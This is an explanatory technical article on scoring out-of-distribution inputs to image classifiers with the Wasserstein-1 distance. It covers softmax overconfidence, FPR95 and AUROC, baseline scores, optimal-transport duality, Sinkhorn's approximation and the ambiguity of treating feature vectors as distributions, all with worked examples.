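# Wasserstein-1 Distance to Reference Points as an Out-of-Distribution Score

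## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a trained classifier

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that do not come from the same source as a model's training data. Inputs that do come from that source are usually called in-distribution (ID). An image classifier with ten classes assigns one of them to any input, whether it is a photograph of an apple, a handwritten page or a screen of static. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and computes one number for each input, the OOD score, which is compared with a threshold to decide whether the classifier's answer is worth using.

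Researchers have built such scores from probabilities, densities and distances. One group uses the Wasserstein-1 distance, which comes from optimal transport. It is the least total work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of mass moved times the distance it travels. A detector of this kind measures how far the network's internal representation of an input lies from a reference, which may be a fixed vector, a class label, a stored example or a whole data set.

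### One image through a classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane and truck, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Suppose a test image enters a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. The convolutional layers turn the pixels into 512 activation maps, each a small grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. The network then averages each map to a single number, which gives the feature vector f of 512 numbers. The layer that produces f is the penultimate layer, just before the class outputs.

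Averaging each map loses information, so f is already a summary of what the network computed. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) improved several detectors by adding back each map's peak or spread.

The last layer multiplies f by a weight matrix and adds a bias, ℓ = Wf + b, which gives one number per class. These numbers are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

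p_c = exp(ℓ_c) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

The probabilities are all positive and sum to one, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest.

### Why softmax can be confident about an unknown class

Softmax probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so they cannot represent "none of these". They also depend only on the gaps between logits, not on their overall level. Suppose a three-class classifier gives one image logits of (11, 4, 3) and another (7, 0, −1). The second image has less support for every class, but each logit is exactly 4 lower, so the gaps are the same and both images get a top probability of 0.999. A gap of 7 is enough for near-certainty because the exponential turns it into a ratio of about 1,100 to 1.

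Real networks can assign high confidence to unfamiliar inputs. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a CIFAR-10 classifier had a softmax confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 on a picture of a house number from the SVHN data set. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. The problem also varies between training runs. In the experiments in *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), some ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers labelled SVHN digits with high confidence on only some random seeds.

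*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for the large class of networks with ReLU activations, scaling up almost any input far enough makes the network nearly certain of one class. These networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into finitely many regions and apply a single linear formula in each. As almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually stays in one region, where each logit has the form αv_c + a_c. The class with the largest v_c then pulls ahead of the others in proportion to α, so its softmax probability tends to 1. The only condition is that no two classes share the same linear weights in a region, which is very mild. But pixel values are bounded, so images cannot be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem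 does not apply directly to them.

Softmax confidence can still be useful for detection. In the noise experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a real digit got a higher confidence than a noise image about 90% of the time. A detector's score doesn't have to be an accurate probability, as long as it ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones.

### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

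A post-hoc score is one that users can compute from a trained network without changing or retraining it. Here, a high score means ID. The user picks a threshold, accepts inputs at or above it and rejects the rest. Users commonly choose the threshold that accepts 95% of a held-out set of ID inputs. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that this threshold also accepts, so lower is better.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. It does not require choosing a threshold. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

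Both are easy to compute by hand on ten made-up scores. Say six ID images score 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.80 and 0.60, and four OOD images score as follows:

| OOD score | ID scores above it | Accepted at threshold 0.60? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 4 of 6 | yes |
| 0.70 | 5 of 6 | yes |
| 0.55 | 6 of 6 | no |
| 0.40 | 6 of 6 | no |

With only six ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold is 0.60. Two of the four OOD images also pass, so FPR95 is 50%. The score correctly ranks 4 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 21 of the 6 × 4 = 24 ID–OOD pairs, so AUROC is 87.5%.

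If the lowest ID score rises from 0.60 to 0.75, FPR95 halves to 25%, while AUROC rises only to 91.7%. FPR95 depends heavily on the few ID inputs with the lowest scores, and a method can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other.

Published numbers can also depend on which class is treated as positive, so that convention needs checking. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark for this field, gives high scores to OOD inputs and treats OOD as the positive class. Read literally, "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" then means the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the toy set, that is 2 of 6, or 33%, instead of 50%. AUROC is the same under either convention because reversing both the scores and the classes doesn't change any pairwise comparison.

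A scalar score may flag an input as unfamiliar, but whatever the threshold, it gives little help in telling a new kind of object from a corrupted picture of a familiar one. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) proved in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that, under a weak condition, several different input distributions can produce exactly the same distribution of scores.

### Near and far test sets

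The difficulty of OOD detection depends on which unfamiliar inputs the tester chooses. Zhang and colleagues divide them into near-OOD and far-OOD sets. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show specific objects but from other classes. The far-OOD sets are MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures (surface patterns) and Places365 (scenes). These differ from CIFAR-10 in both content and low-level statistics, so they should be easier to detect. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 as a near-OOD set, and the other sets stay the same. The benchmark's curators also removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

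The labels "near" and "far" describe the images, though, and a given score may not detect far sets more easily than near ones. Using the largest softmax probability on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 88.0% on the near sets and 90.7% on the far ones. On CIFAR-100, the average was higher on the near sets (80.3%) than on the far ones (77.8%). In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) instead grouped test sets by distance, measured with the image and text representations of a separate model, CLIP. They placed SVHN in a middle group for CIFAR classifiers.

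The benchmark's convention is to define OOD by class, so a blurry photo of a dog is still ID. Most detectors handle such images badly. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and restyled images to the ID set of their large ImageNet test, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 points.

### Five scores for comparison

The table lists a few established scores to compare any new score with. In it, c indexes the C classes, μ_c is the average training feature vector of class c (its prototype), and S is a covariance matrix that describes the spread of training features around their own class prototypes. The vector f̂ is f divided by its Euclidean length, and f̂_(k) is the k-th nearest training feature to f̂.

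| Score | Formula (high means ID) | What it measures | Stored training statistics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | max_c p_c | The probability of the predicted class | None |
| Energy | log Σ_c exp(ℓ_c) | The overall level of the logits, dominated by the largest | None |
| Generalised entropy (GEN) | −Σ_m [p_m(1 − p_m)]^γ, over the M largest probabilities | How close the prediction is to a clean one-class answer | None |
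| Mahalanobis | −min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ_c) | Squared distance to the nearest prototype, scaled by the usual spread in each direction | C prototypes and S |
| k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) | −‖f̂ − f̂_(k)‖ | Distance to the k-th closest training example | Training feature vectors |

Energy is the negative of the formula in the table, so low energy means ID. It retains information that softmax discards. For the two made-up images above, the formula gives 11.0 and 7.0, while MSP is 0.999 for both. Liu and colleagues found energies of −11.19 and −7.11 for their real pair. They also showed that the logarithm of MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher largest logit, so the differences in the two terms partly cancel. On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, replacing MSP with energy cut the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 51.0% to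 33.0%. On texture images, however, FPR95 improved from 59.3% to 52.8% while AUROC dropped from 88.5% to 85.2%, so the two metrics disagreed on real data as they did in the toy example.

GEN, by contrast, uses only the probabilities. In *GEN*, Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023) wanted a score that reacts sharply to small departures from certainty. The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1, and DEEL-AI's software documentation, *Generalized Entropy*, gives 0.1 as the value originally suggested. With two classes and γ = 0.1, probabilities of (0.999, 0.001) score −1.00 and probabilities of (0.99, 0.01) score −1.26, although their MSPs differ by less than 0.01. When there are many classes, keeping only the M largest probabilities prevents the many tiny, noisy values from dominating the sum.

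The last two scores look at features instead of outputs. The Mahalanobis score, which Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, set out in full, assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. KNN makes no such assumption, but it has a larger memory bill. For CIFAR-10 and 512 features, the Mahalanobis score needs ten prototypes and one 512 × 512 matrix, about 267,000 numbers. KNN over the full training set needs 50,000 × 512, or 25.6 million. Zhang and colleagues add that KNN can be far slower at test time, and that keeping representations of training examples exposes a system to privacy attacks. (Even the scores with "None" in the last column need some ID data once, to set the threshold.)

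Using stored data can improve detection. In the benchmark's near-OOD test on CIFAR-10, KNN reached an AUROC of 90.6%, against 88.0% for MSP, 87.6% for energy and 84.2% for Mahalanobis. On CIFAR-100 the Mahalanobis score fell to 58.7%, not far above chance. Kim and Yoon credit Müller and Hein with a simple repair, which is to divide each feature vector by its length before measuring distances. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier take this repair as evidence that the raw features had an unfavourable geometry, so the use of a distance is probably not to blame. They also find that the best detector changes with the network and the kind of shift, so a comparison between scores means little unless they all run on the same trained classifier.

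### Work as a score

Output-based scores take little computation but don't use the geometry of the features, while feature-based scores use it but require stored training statistics. A Wasserstein score with a fixed reference is an attempt to use the geometry without storing those statistics. It treats the input's normalised feature vector f̂ as mass distributed over different locations. The score is the least work needed to reshape this distribution into the reference, where work is the amount of mass moved times the distance it moves. A high score suggests an unfamiliar input if the reference represents typical training data, but may not if the reference is uniform.

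WOOD, introduced by Wang and colleagues in 2021, was an early OOD detection method based on the Wasserstein distance. *Detecting OOD Samples via Optimal Transport Scoring Function* (Gao, He and Pu, 2025) applied the distance to penultimate features. Its detector, OTOD, measures the distance from f̂ to two fixed vectors and uses no training data when scoring an input.

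## The Wasserstein-1 distance and its dual form

Finding the least work needed to turn one distribution into another means comparing every way of moving the mass. *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) traces the problem to the French mathematician Gaspard Monge, who asked in 1781 how to move a pile of sand into a prescribed shape with the least effort. In Monge's version, all the sand at one place must go to a single destination. Such a move can be impossible, since one heap can't fill two holes without splitting. In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich dropped the restriction and let the mass at one place go to several others.

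### Couplings and the definition of W1

Take two distributions on the points 0, 1 and 2: P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and Q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). A coupling, or transport plan, is a table π whose entry π_ij is the amount of mass that goes from point i to point j. No entry can be negative. Row i must add up to P's mass at i, and column j must add up to Q's mass at j. One such plan is:

| From | To 0 | To 1 | To 2 | Total (P) |
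| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total (Q) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |

The diagonal holds the mass that does not move. Only 0.3 moves, from 0 to 2, so with ordinary distance as the ground cost, the plan's total cost is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Moving 0.3 from 0 to 1 and another 0.3 from 1 to 2 has the same total cost. A plan that ignores distance and spreads the mass from every point in the proportions of Q, so that π_ij = p_i q_j, has a higher cost of 1.0.

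The Wasserstein-1 distance is the lowest cost that any coupling achieves:

W1(P, Q) = min over couplings π of Σ_ij π_ij d(x_i, x_j)

Here d(x_i, x_j) is the distance between the two points. For continuous distributions, an integral replaces the sum. Gao and colleagues define a family of distances W_p, which raise d to the power p inside the integral and take the p-th root of the result. W1 is the case p = 1.

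W1 is itself a distance. It is symmetric, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also obeys the triangle inequality, because following a plan from P to Q with a plan from Q to R gives a plan from P to R whose average distance moved is at most the sum of the other two. But a coupling exists only if both sides have non-negative mass and the same total mass, and an arbitrary vector may violate both conditions.

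### The dual form

The table above shows that W1 is at most 0.6, but it doesn't rule out a plan with a lower total, and there are infinitely many plans to check. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality avoids this search by expressing W1 as a maximum.

A function ψ is 1-Lipschitz if |ψ(x) − ψ(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of points, which means that its value never changes by more than the distance travelled. The theorem is:

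W1(P, Q) = max over 1-Lipschitz ψ of [mean of ψ under P − mean of ψ under Q]

So W1 is the largest difference between the mean of a 1-Lipschitz function under P and its mean under Q. The function ψ(x) = −x is 1-Lipschitz, and in the example its mean is −0.7 under P and −1.3 under Q, a difference of 0.6.

Half of the theorem has a short proof. Let π be any coupling and ψ any 1-Lipschitz function. The rows of π add up to P, so the mean of ψ under P is Σ_ij π_ij ψ(x_i). The columns add up to Q, so the mean under Q is Σ_ij π_ij ψ(x_j). Subtracting gives

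mean under P − mean under Q = Σ_ij π_ij [ψ(x_i) − ψ(x_j)] ≤ Σ_ij π_ij d(x_i, x_j)

The inequality holds because each bracket is at most d(x_i, x_j) and no π_ij is negative. Every 1-Lipschitz function therefore gives a lower bound on the cost of every plan. The function −x gives a lower bound of 0.6, and the table shows that a cost of 0.6 is possible, so W1 is exactly 0.6. *Functional Analysis* (2021) recommends this as a general test, since a plan is optimal if its cost equals the lower bound from some 1-Lipschitz function.

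A badly chosen function gives a valid but weak bound. For example, ψ(x) = |x − 1| has mean 0.7 under both distributions, so it gives only the bound W1 ≥ 0. The bound is tight only if ψ falls by the full distance along every route that carries mass.

Adding a constant to ψ doesn't change the gap between the two means as long as P and Q have the same total mass, because both means rise by the same amount. If the totals differ, a large enough constant (positive or negative) makes the gap arbitrarily large, so the maximum is infinite. The dual form therefore doesn't give a usable distance between unequal masses either.

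Gao and colleagues also require ψ to be "c-convex", a condition from the general theory of transport costs. This requirement is redundant here because every 1-Lipschitz function is c-convex when the ground cost is a distance.

### Why the two values meet

The short proof does not rule out that the best function gives a value below the cost of the best plan. Linear programming, the theory of optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, shows that the two are equal. It applies because the cost of a plan and the row and column conditions are all linear in the entries π_ij.

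Peyré and Cuturi explain the dual problem with prices. A company has p_i units of goods at warehouse i and needs q_j units at factory j. Shipping one unit from i to j costs d_ij. A contractor offers to move all the goods for a collection price φ_i per unit at each warehouse and a delivery price η_j per unit at each factory. The company accepts only if φ_i + η_j ≤ d_ij on every route. Under that condition, the contractor's bill, Σ_i φ_i p_i + Σ_j η_j q_j, can't exceed the cost of any shipping plan. The contractor chooses the prices that maximize the bill.

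The network simplex algorithm shows why the largest bill equals the cost of the cheapest plan. It starts from a plan whose active routes form no closed loop and chooses prices with φ_i + η_j = d_ij on each of those routes, so the bill equals the plan's cost. If φ_i + η_j ≤ d_ij on all other routes too, the bill is a lower bound on the cost of every plan, so the current plan is optimal. Otherwise some route has φ_i + η_j > d_ij. Sending θ units along that route, and adjusting the other routes to keep the totals right, changes the cost by θ(d_ij − φ_i − η_j), which is negative whenever θ is positive.

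Suppose the algorithm starts from a wasteful plan for the example. This plan sends 0.2 from 0 to 1, 0.3 from 0 to 2 and 0.2 from 1 back to 0, and leaves the rest in place. It costs 1.0. Setting the first collection price to zero determines the others:

- φ = (0, −1, −2) and η = (2, 1, 2), with a bill of 1.0.
- Leaving mass at 0 costs nothing, but these prices charge φ_0 + η_0 = 2 for it, which breaks the limit.
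- Keeping 0.2 at 0 instead of exchanging it with mass from 1 saves 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and the result is the plan in the table.
- The prices φ = (0, −1, −2) and η = (0, 1, 2) now match every active route, and φ_i + η_j = j − i never exceeds |i − j|. The bill is 0.6, and the algorithm stops.

The collection prices are the function −x. There are finitely many plans without loops, and standard rules prevent the algorithm from cycling between plans of equal cost. So for finite lists of points, the algorithm always ends with a plan and a set of prices that have the same total.

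One step remains, because the linear programme has two lists of prices and the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula has one function. Given any permitted prices, define

ψ(x) = min_j [d(x, x_j) − η_j]

By the triangle inequality, each term in the brackets is 1-Lipschitz in x, and so is their minimum. The constraint on φ and η implies ψ(x_i) ≥ φ_i. At x = x_j, the jth term equals −η_j because d(x_j, x_j) = 0, so ψ(x_j) ≤ −η_j. Replacing φ by ψ and η by −ψ therefore never lowers the dual objective. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) and *A Foundational Theory of Quantitative Abstraction* (2025) make the same reduction. The reduction requires the ground cost to be a distance, which is why W1 has a simpler dual than, for example, the version with squared distances.

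For continuous distributions the programme has infinitely many unknowns and the proof is harder, but the formula still holds if the average distance to some fixed point is finite. *Risk Measures on Lipschitz Spaces* (2026) refers readers to Villani's *Optimal Transport* (2009) for the details.

### Closed forms

In several cases a direct formula gives W1, without any search over plans or functions. The derivations below follow from the definitions.

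**Distributions on a line.** Let F_P(x) be the share of P's mass at or below x, the cumulative distribution function, and define F_Q in the same way. At any position x, P has F_P(x) to the left and the target Q has F_Q(x). At least |F_P(x) − F_Q(x)| of mass must therefore cross x, whatever the plan. Adding this up along the line gives a lower bound on the cost:

W1(P, Q) = ∫ |F_P(x) − F_Q(x)| dx

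This is the area between the two curves. A plan can achieve it by matching the mass in order from left to right, so that the leftmost part of P goes to the leftmost part of Q. Mass then never crosses the same position in both directions, so no movement is wasted. In the example, the cumulative values are (0.5, 0.8, 1) and (0.2, 0.5, 1). The curves differ by 0.3 over two intervals of length 1, so the area is 0.6.

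**Equal-sized samples on a line.** If each side consists of n numbers with mass 1/n each, matching in order pairs the smallest with the smallest, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. W1 is the average absolute difference of the sorted values:

W1 = (1/n) Σ_k |x_(k) − y_(k)|

where x_(k) is the k-th smallest number in the first sample. For the samples (3, 0, 1) and (2, 5, 2), the sorted lists are (0, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 5), and W1 = (2 + 1 + 2)/3 ≈ 1.67. Pairing the numbers in their original order would give 2.33. Since the formula sorts first, W1 doesn't depend on the order in which either sample lists its numbers.

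**A cost of 0 or 1.** Suppose that staying put costs nothing and every move costs 1, however far it goes. The most mass that can stay at point i is the smaller of p_i and q_i. Everything else has to move, so

W1 = 1 − Σ_i min(p_i, q_i) = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

This is the total variation distance (TV). In the example it is 1 − (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.3. Peyré and Cuturi omit the factor of one half in one statement of this result, which would double the answer. TV does not depend on how far mass travels. If the third point moves from 2 to 10, TV is still 0.3, while W1 with ordinary distance rises from 0.6 to 3.0.

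**A single point on one side.** If Q puts all its mass at one point y, there is only one possible coupling, which sends everything to y. W1 is then the mean distance to that point:

W1(P, y) = Σ_i p_i d(x_i, y)

For P and the point 0, this gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. The mean distance to a point can differ from the distance between that point and the distribution's mean. For example, a distribution with half its mass at 0 and half at 2 has its mean at 1, but its W1 distance from the point 1 is 1, since all of its mass has to move one unit.

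Suppose Q is P shifted by a nonzero vector t in Euclidean space. Moving every piece of mass by t turns P into Q, and each piece travels a distance ‖t‖, so W1 is at most ‖t‖. For the lower bound, take ψ(x) = −⟨t, x⟩/‖t‖, which measures position along the direction opposite to the shift. This function is 1-Lipschitz, and its mean is ‖t‖ lower under Q than under P. Hence W1 = ‖t‖, whatever the shape of P. More generally, W1 between any two distributions is at least the distance between their means, which follows from using the same kind of function along the line between the means.

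### The general discrete problem

Without one of these shortcuts, a solver must solve the full linear programme. Two distributions on n and m points give nm unknowns and n + m constraints, one of which is redundant. With 512 points on each side, there are 262,144 unknowns. However, Peyré and Cuturi show that there is always an optimal plan with at most n + m − 1 active routes, or 1,023 in this case.

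When two samples in more than one dimension each have n points of mass 1/n, some optimal plan pairs the points one to one, although the definition allows mass to be split. Checking every pairing is infeasible even for n = 70, where there are more than 10^100 of them. The network simplex avoids this enumeration, but its running time still grows quickly. *Sinkhorn Distances* (Cuturi, 2013) put the running time of exact solvers at roughly n³ log n or more for a general ground cost, so doubling the number of points makes the computation at least eight times longer. At the time, computing one distance between distributions on a few hundred points could take more than a few seconds, which would be a problem for a detector that needs a new distance for every input.

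### Sinkhorn's approximation

Cuturi proposed solving a slightly different problem that is much faster. It adds a reward for spreading mass over many routes:

minimise Σ_ij π_ij d_ij − ε H(π), where H(π) = −Σ_ij π_ij (log π_ij − 1)

H is the entropy of the plan, up to a constant, and ε > 0 sets the strength of the reward. (Cuturi's paper uses λ = 1/ε instead.) Attaching prices φ_i and η_j to the row and column conditions and setting the derivative with respect to π_ij to zero gives d_ij + ε log π_ij = φ_i + η_j. The solution therefore has the form

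π_ij = u_i K_ij v_j, with K_ij = exp(−d_ij/ε), u_i = exp(φ_i/ε) and v_j = exp(η_j/ε)

Only n + m numbers are now unknown, instead of nm. Sinkhorn's algorithm starts with every v_j equal to 1 and repeats two updates:

u_i ← p_i / Σ_j K_ij v_j

v_j ← q_j / Σ_i K_ij u_i

The first update corrects the row totals, and the second corrects the column totals but makes the row totals wrong again. In the example with ε = 1, the column totals after the first row update are (0.41, 0.34, 0.24) instead of Q's (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The column update fixes this but leaves row totals of (0.36, 0.31, 0.33) instead of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). With further rounds, both sets of totals converge to the right values.

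The final plan depends on ε. Solving the equations for the example gives:

| ε | Transport cost of the plan |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 0.614 |
| 1 | 0.695 |
| Very large | 1.000 |

As ε grows, the plan stops depending on distance and approaches p_i q_j, the earlier plan with a transport cost of 1.0. As ε approaches zero, the plan approaches an even mixture of the two plans with a transport cost of 0.6, because that mixture has the highest entropy of all the optimal plans.

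Each round consists of matrix–vector products, which take about nm multiplications and suit graphics processors. Cuturi also computes many distances from the same distribution in one batch. A small ε slows convergence and causes numerical problems. With ε = 0.001, a route of length 1 has K_ij = exp(−1000), which a computer stores as zero, and the updates can then divide by zero. Peyré and Cuturi recommend working with logarithms to reduce this problem.

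The approximation is also biased upward. Its transport cost is never lower than W1 and is usually positive even between a distribution and itself. With a very large ε, the cost between P and itself is 0.82. Cuturi compared the two quantities on images of handwritten digits, treating each image as a distribution over a 20 × 20 grid of pixels. Even with weak smoothing, the Sinkhorn values were typically about 10% above the exact ones, though a classifier based on them made fewer errors than one based on exact distances. An excess of exactly 10% on every input wouldn't change the ranking of OOD scores, but one that varies between inputs could, so anyone using Sinkhorn's algorithm in a detector should report ε and the stopping rule.

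### When to compute the dual

The dual is useful in proofs, such as the proof that W1 is at least the distance between the means. Computing W1 doesn't require the dual in the closed-form cases. For two lists of numbers, sorting is enough, and for a single-point reference, W1 is the average distance to that point. For moderately sized lists of points in several dimensions, an exact solver finds the transport plan and the dual variables together, and Sinkhorn's algorithm gives a faster approximation.

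The dual is the practical choice when the distributions are too large or complicated to list but can be sampled. The standard example is the Wasserstein GAN, an image generator trained to reduce the W1 distance between its output and real data. Thickstun notes in *Kantorovich-Rubinstein Duality* that finding the best coupling is intractable in this setting, while the dual turns the task into a search over 1-Lipschitz functions. A neural network, usually called a critic, can serve as ψ.

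For smooth functions on Euclidean space, the Lipschitz condition is equivalent to the gradient having length at most 1 everywhere, which is easier to build into training than a condition on all pairs of points. If the network satisfies the condition but isn't the best possible function, the gap between its true means under the two distributions is below W1. If it breaks the condition, the gap can be above W1, and it no longer bounds W1 unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known.

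## Turning a feature vector into a distribution

W1 compares distributions, but the penultimate layer outputs a list of numbers. To compute W1, one must first decide how those numbers determine where the mass lies and how much of it there is. Gao and colleagues write only that the normalised vector "can be approximated as a d-dimensional distribution", which leaves the choice open. There are three natural readings, and which of two vectors is closer to a third can depend on the reading used. The worked examples below follow from the definition of W1 and don't come from the cited papers.

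Take a small feature vector, f = (1, 2, 2, 4). Its Euclidean length is √(1 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 5, so f̂ = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8). The examples compare it with two other vectors of length 1:

- ĝ = (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which has the same coordinates in reverse order
- ĥ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is flat

### Coordinates as samples on a line

One option is to treat the four coordinates as four sample values on the number line, each with mass 1/4. W1 is then the average absolute difference between corresponding sorted values. The sorted lists for f̂ and ĝ are identical, so their distance is 0. The distance from f̂ to ĥ is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3)/4 = 0.2.

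This reading works for any two vectors with the same number of coordinates. The coordinates can be negative because each one is treated as a position, not an amount. However, sorting discards which channel produced each value, and the classifier depends on that information. For example, a class with weights (0, 0, 0, 1) gets a logit of 4 from f but 1 from the same numbers in reverse order.

Dividing the feature vector by its length removes the overall strength of the activations but keeps their profile, meaning whether a few channels carry most of the activity or many share it. Hassan and colleagues note that OOD images tend to produce weaker and more uniform activations than ID images. The difference in uniformity remains after the division, so the profile may still help with detection.

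### Coordinates as amounts of mass

Alternatively, each coordinate can be the amount of mass in its own bin, as in a histogram. The coordinates must then be nonnegative and sum to one, and the distance also requires a ground cost for moving mass between bins.

ResNet-18 features are never negative because they are averages of ReLU outputs. Logits and the features of many other networks can be negative. Setting negative values to zero or applying a softmax would fix this, but the two methods give different distributions. To make the masses sum to 1, f is divided by its sum of 9, which gives (1/9, 2/9, 2/9, 4/9). The reversed vector has the same masses in reverse order, and the flat vector has 1/4 in each bin.

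The ground cost is harder. If moving a unit of mass from bin i to bin j costs |i − j|, turning f's masses into the reversed ones means moving 3/9 across three bins, so W1 = 1. If channels 2 and 4 are swapped in both vectors, the same mass moves only one bin, and W1 drops to 1/3. But swapping two channels in a network, along with the matching weights, doesn't change its outputs, so this distance depends on an arbitrary numbering of the channels.

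Setting the cost to 0 for mass that stays in its channel and 1 for mass that moves to any other avoids the problem and turns W1 into total variation. The distance from f is then 0.33 to the reversed vector and 0.19 to the flat one. But this cost treats every pair of channels as equally different, so it loses the geometry that was the reason for using W1. A more informative cost could use, for example, how often two channels are active together on training images, but the detector would then need training statistics again.

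### The whole vector as one point

The third reading puts all the mass at a single point, f̂, in d-dimensional space. W1 between two such distributions is the Euclidean distance between their points, which is 0.85 from f̂ to ĝ and 0.45 from f̂ to ĥ.

The Euclidean distance between two unit vectors at an angle θ is √(2 − 2 cos θ), so it depends only on the angle. The KNN score already uses this distance. W1 between two single points equals the same distance, so calling it W1 adds nothing in that case.

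| Reading | Distance from f to the reversed vector | Distance from f to the flat vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samples on a line | 0 | 0.20 |
| Masses, every move costs 1 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Masses, cost is the difference in channel number | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One point | 0.85 | 0.45 |

The sizes of the distances can't be compared between rows, but which vector is closer can be. The reversed vector is closer when coordinates are treated as samples, and the flat vector is closer in every other row. A paper that reports a "W1 distance between feature vectors" without specifying which reading it uses has therefore not defined its score.

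### Average distance and the empty middle

Under the point reading, W1 is the average distance from f̂ to the members of the data set when the reference is a whole data set. If half the data lie at ĝ and half at ĥ, W1 is (0.85 + 0.45)/2 = 0.65.

Average distance is a poor measure of familiarity when the data form clusters. Suppose half the data lie at −1 and half at 1, with nothing in between:

- The point 0 is 1 away from all the data, so its average distance is 1.
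- The point 1 is the centre of a cluster. It is 0 away from half the data and 2 away from the other half, so its average distance is also 1.

Every position between −1 and 1 has an average distance of exactly 1, because moving towards one cluster means moving the same amount away from the other. No threshold on the average distance can therefore separate the empty middle from the cluster centres.

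The same holds in higher dimensions. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the midpoint of a and b to any data point is at most the average of the distances from a and from b. Averaging over the data gives the same inequality for W1. So the midpoint between two cluster centres can never have a higher out-of-distribution score than both centres.

With more classes the ranking can even reverse. Suppose ten equally large classes have all their features exactly at their prototypes, and the prototypes are orthogonal unit vectors. Each prototype is then at distance 0 from its own class and √2 from the other nine, for an average of 1.27. The unit vector pointing equally towards all ten classes is at distance 1.17 from each of them, so it gets a better score than a perfect class member despite belonging to no class. This happens because the member's own class has only a tenth of the weight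 in the average. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it would have a thousandth.

Taking a minimum over classes repairs this. The detector computes the average distance to each class separately and keeps the smallest:

score = min_c (average distance from f̂ to the members of class c)

Here a high score means out-of-distribution (OOD). In the two-cluster example, the middle still scores 1 while the cluster centre scores 0. In the ten-class example, the corresponding scores are 1.17 and 0.

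Real features seem to have the structure that this repair needs. Kim and Yoon measured the Mahalanobis distance from normalised ResNet-18 features to every class mean on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ID images were close to one class and far from the rest, while OOD images were comparatively far from every class, with no clear nearest one. Their theoretical model shows why averaging the distances would make this difference harder to see. If every ID feature lies within ε of its own class mean, and all the class means are K apart, then each ID feature is at least K − ε from every other mean, so all but one of its distances are large too. The other distances are still useful, as Kim and Yoon improved detection by adding the variance of the distances across classes to the score.

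The minimum doesn't help when a single class has separate clusters. If half the airplane photographs show planes on a runway and half show them in the sky, the same problem occurs between those two groups as between −1 and 1. A KNN score avoids this problem by using only the nearest stored examples.

Under the point reading, a choice between transport plans arises only with several test points, as in a batch.

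### Unit length is not unit mass

Dividing a vector by its Euclidean length makes its squared coordinates sum to one, but the coordinates themselves usually don't. In the example, the coordinates of f̂ sum to 1.8 and those of ĥ sum to 2. If the coordinates are treated as amounts of mass, the two vectors have different total mass, so no coupling between them exists and W1 is undefined.

The entries of a non-negative vector of unit length with d channels can sum to anything from 1, when a single channel is active, to √d, when all are equally active. With 512 channels, the upper limit is about 22.6. Treating the entries as probability mass therefore requires dividing the vector by its sum rather than its length. Dividing by the length first makes no difference, because dividing by the sum cancels it.

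Squaring the coordinates of f̂ also gives a valid distribution, (0.04, 0.16, 0.16, 0.64), and works with negative coordinates. But it places 64% of the mass in the fourth bin, while dividing by the sum places 44% there. Readers therefore cannot tell from the phrase "normalised features" which distribution a method uses.

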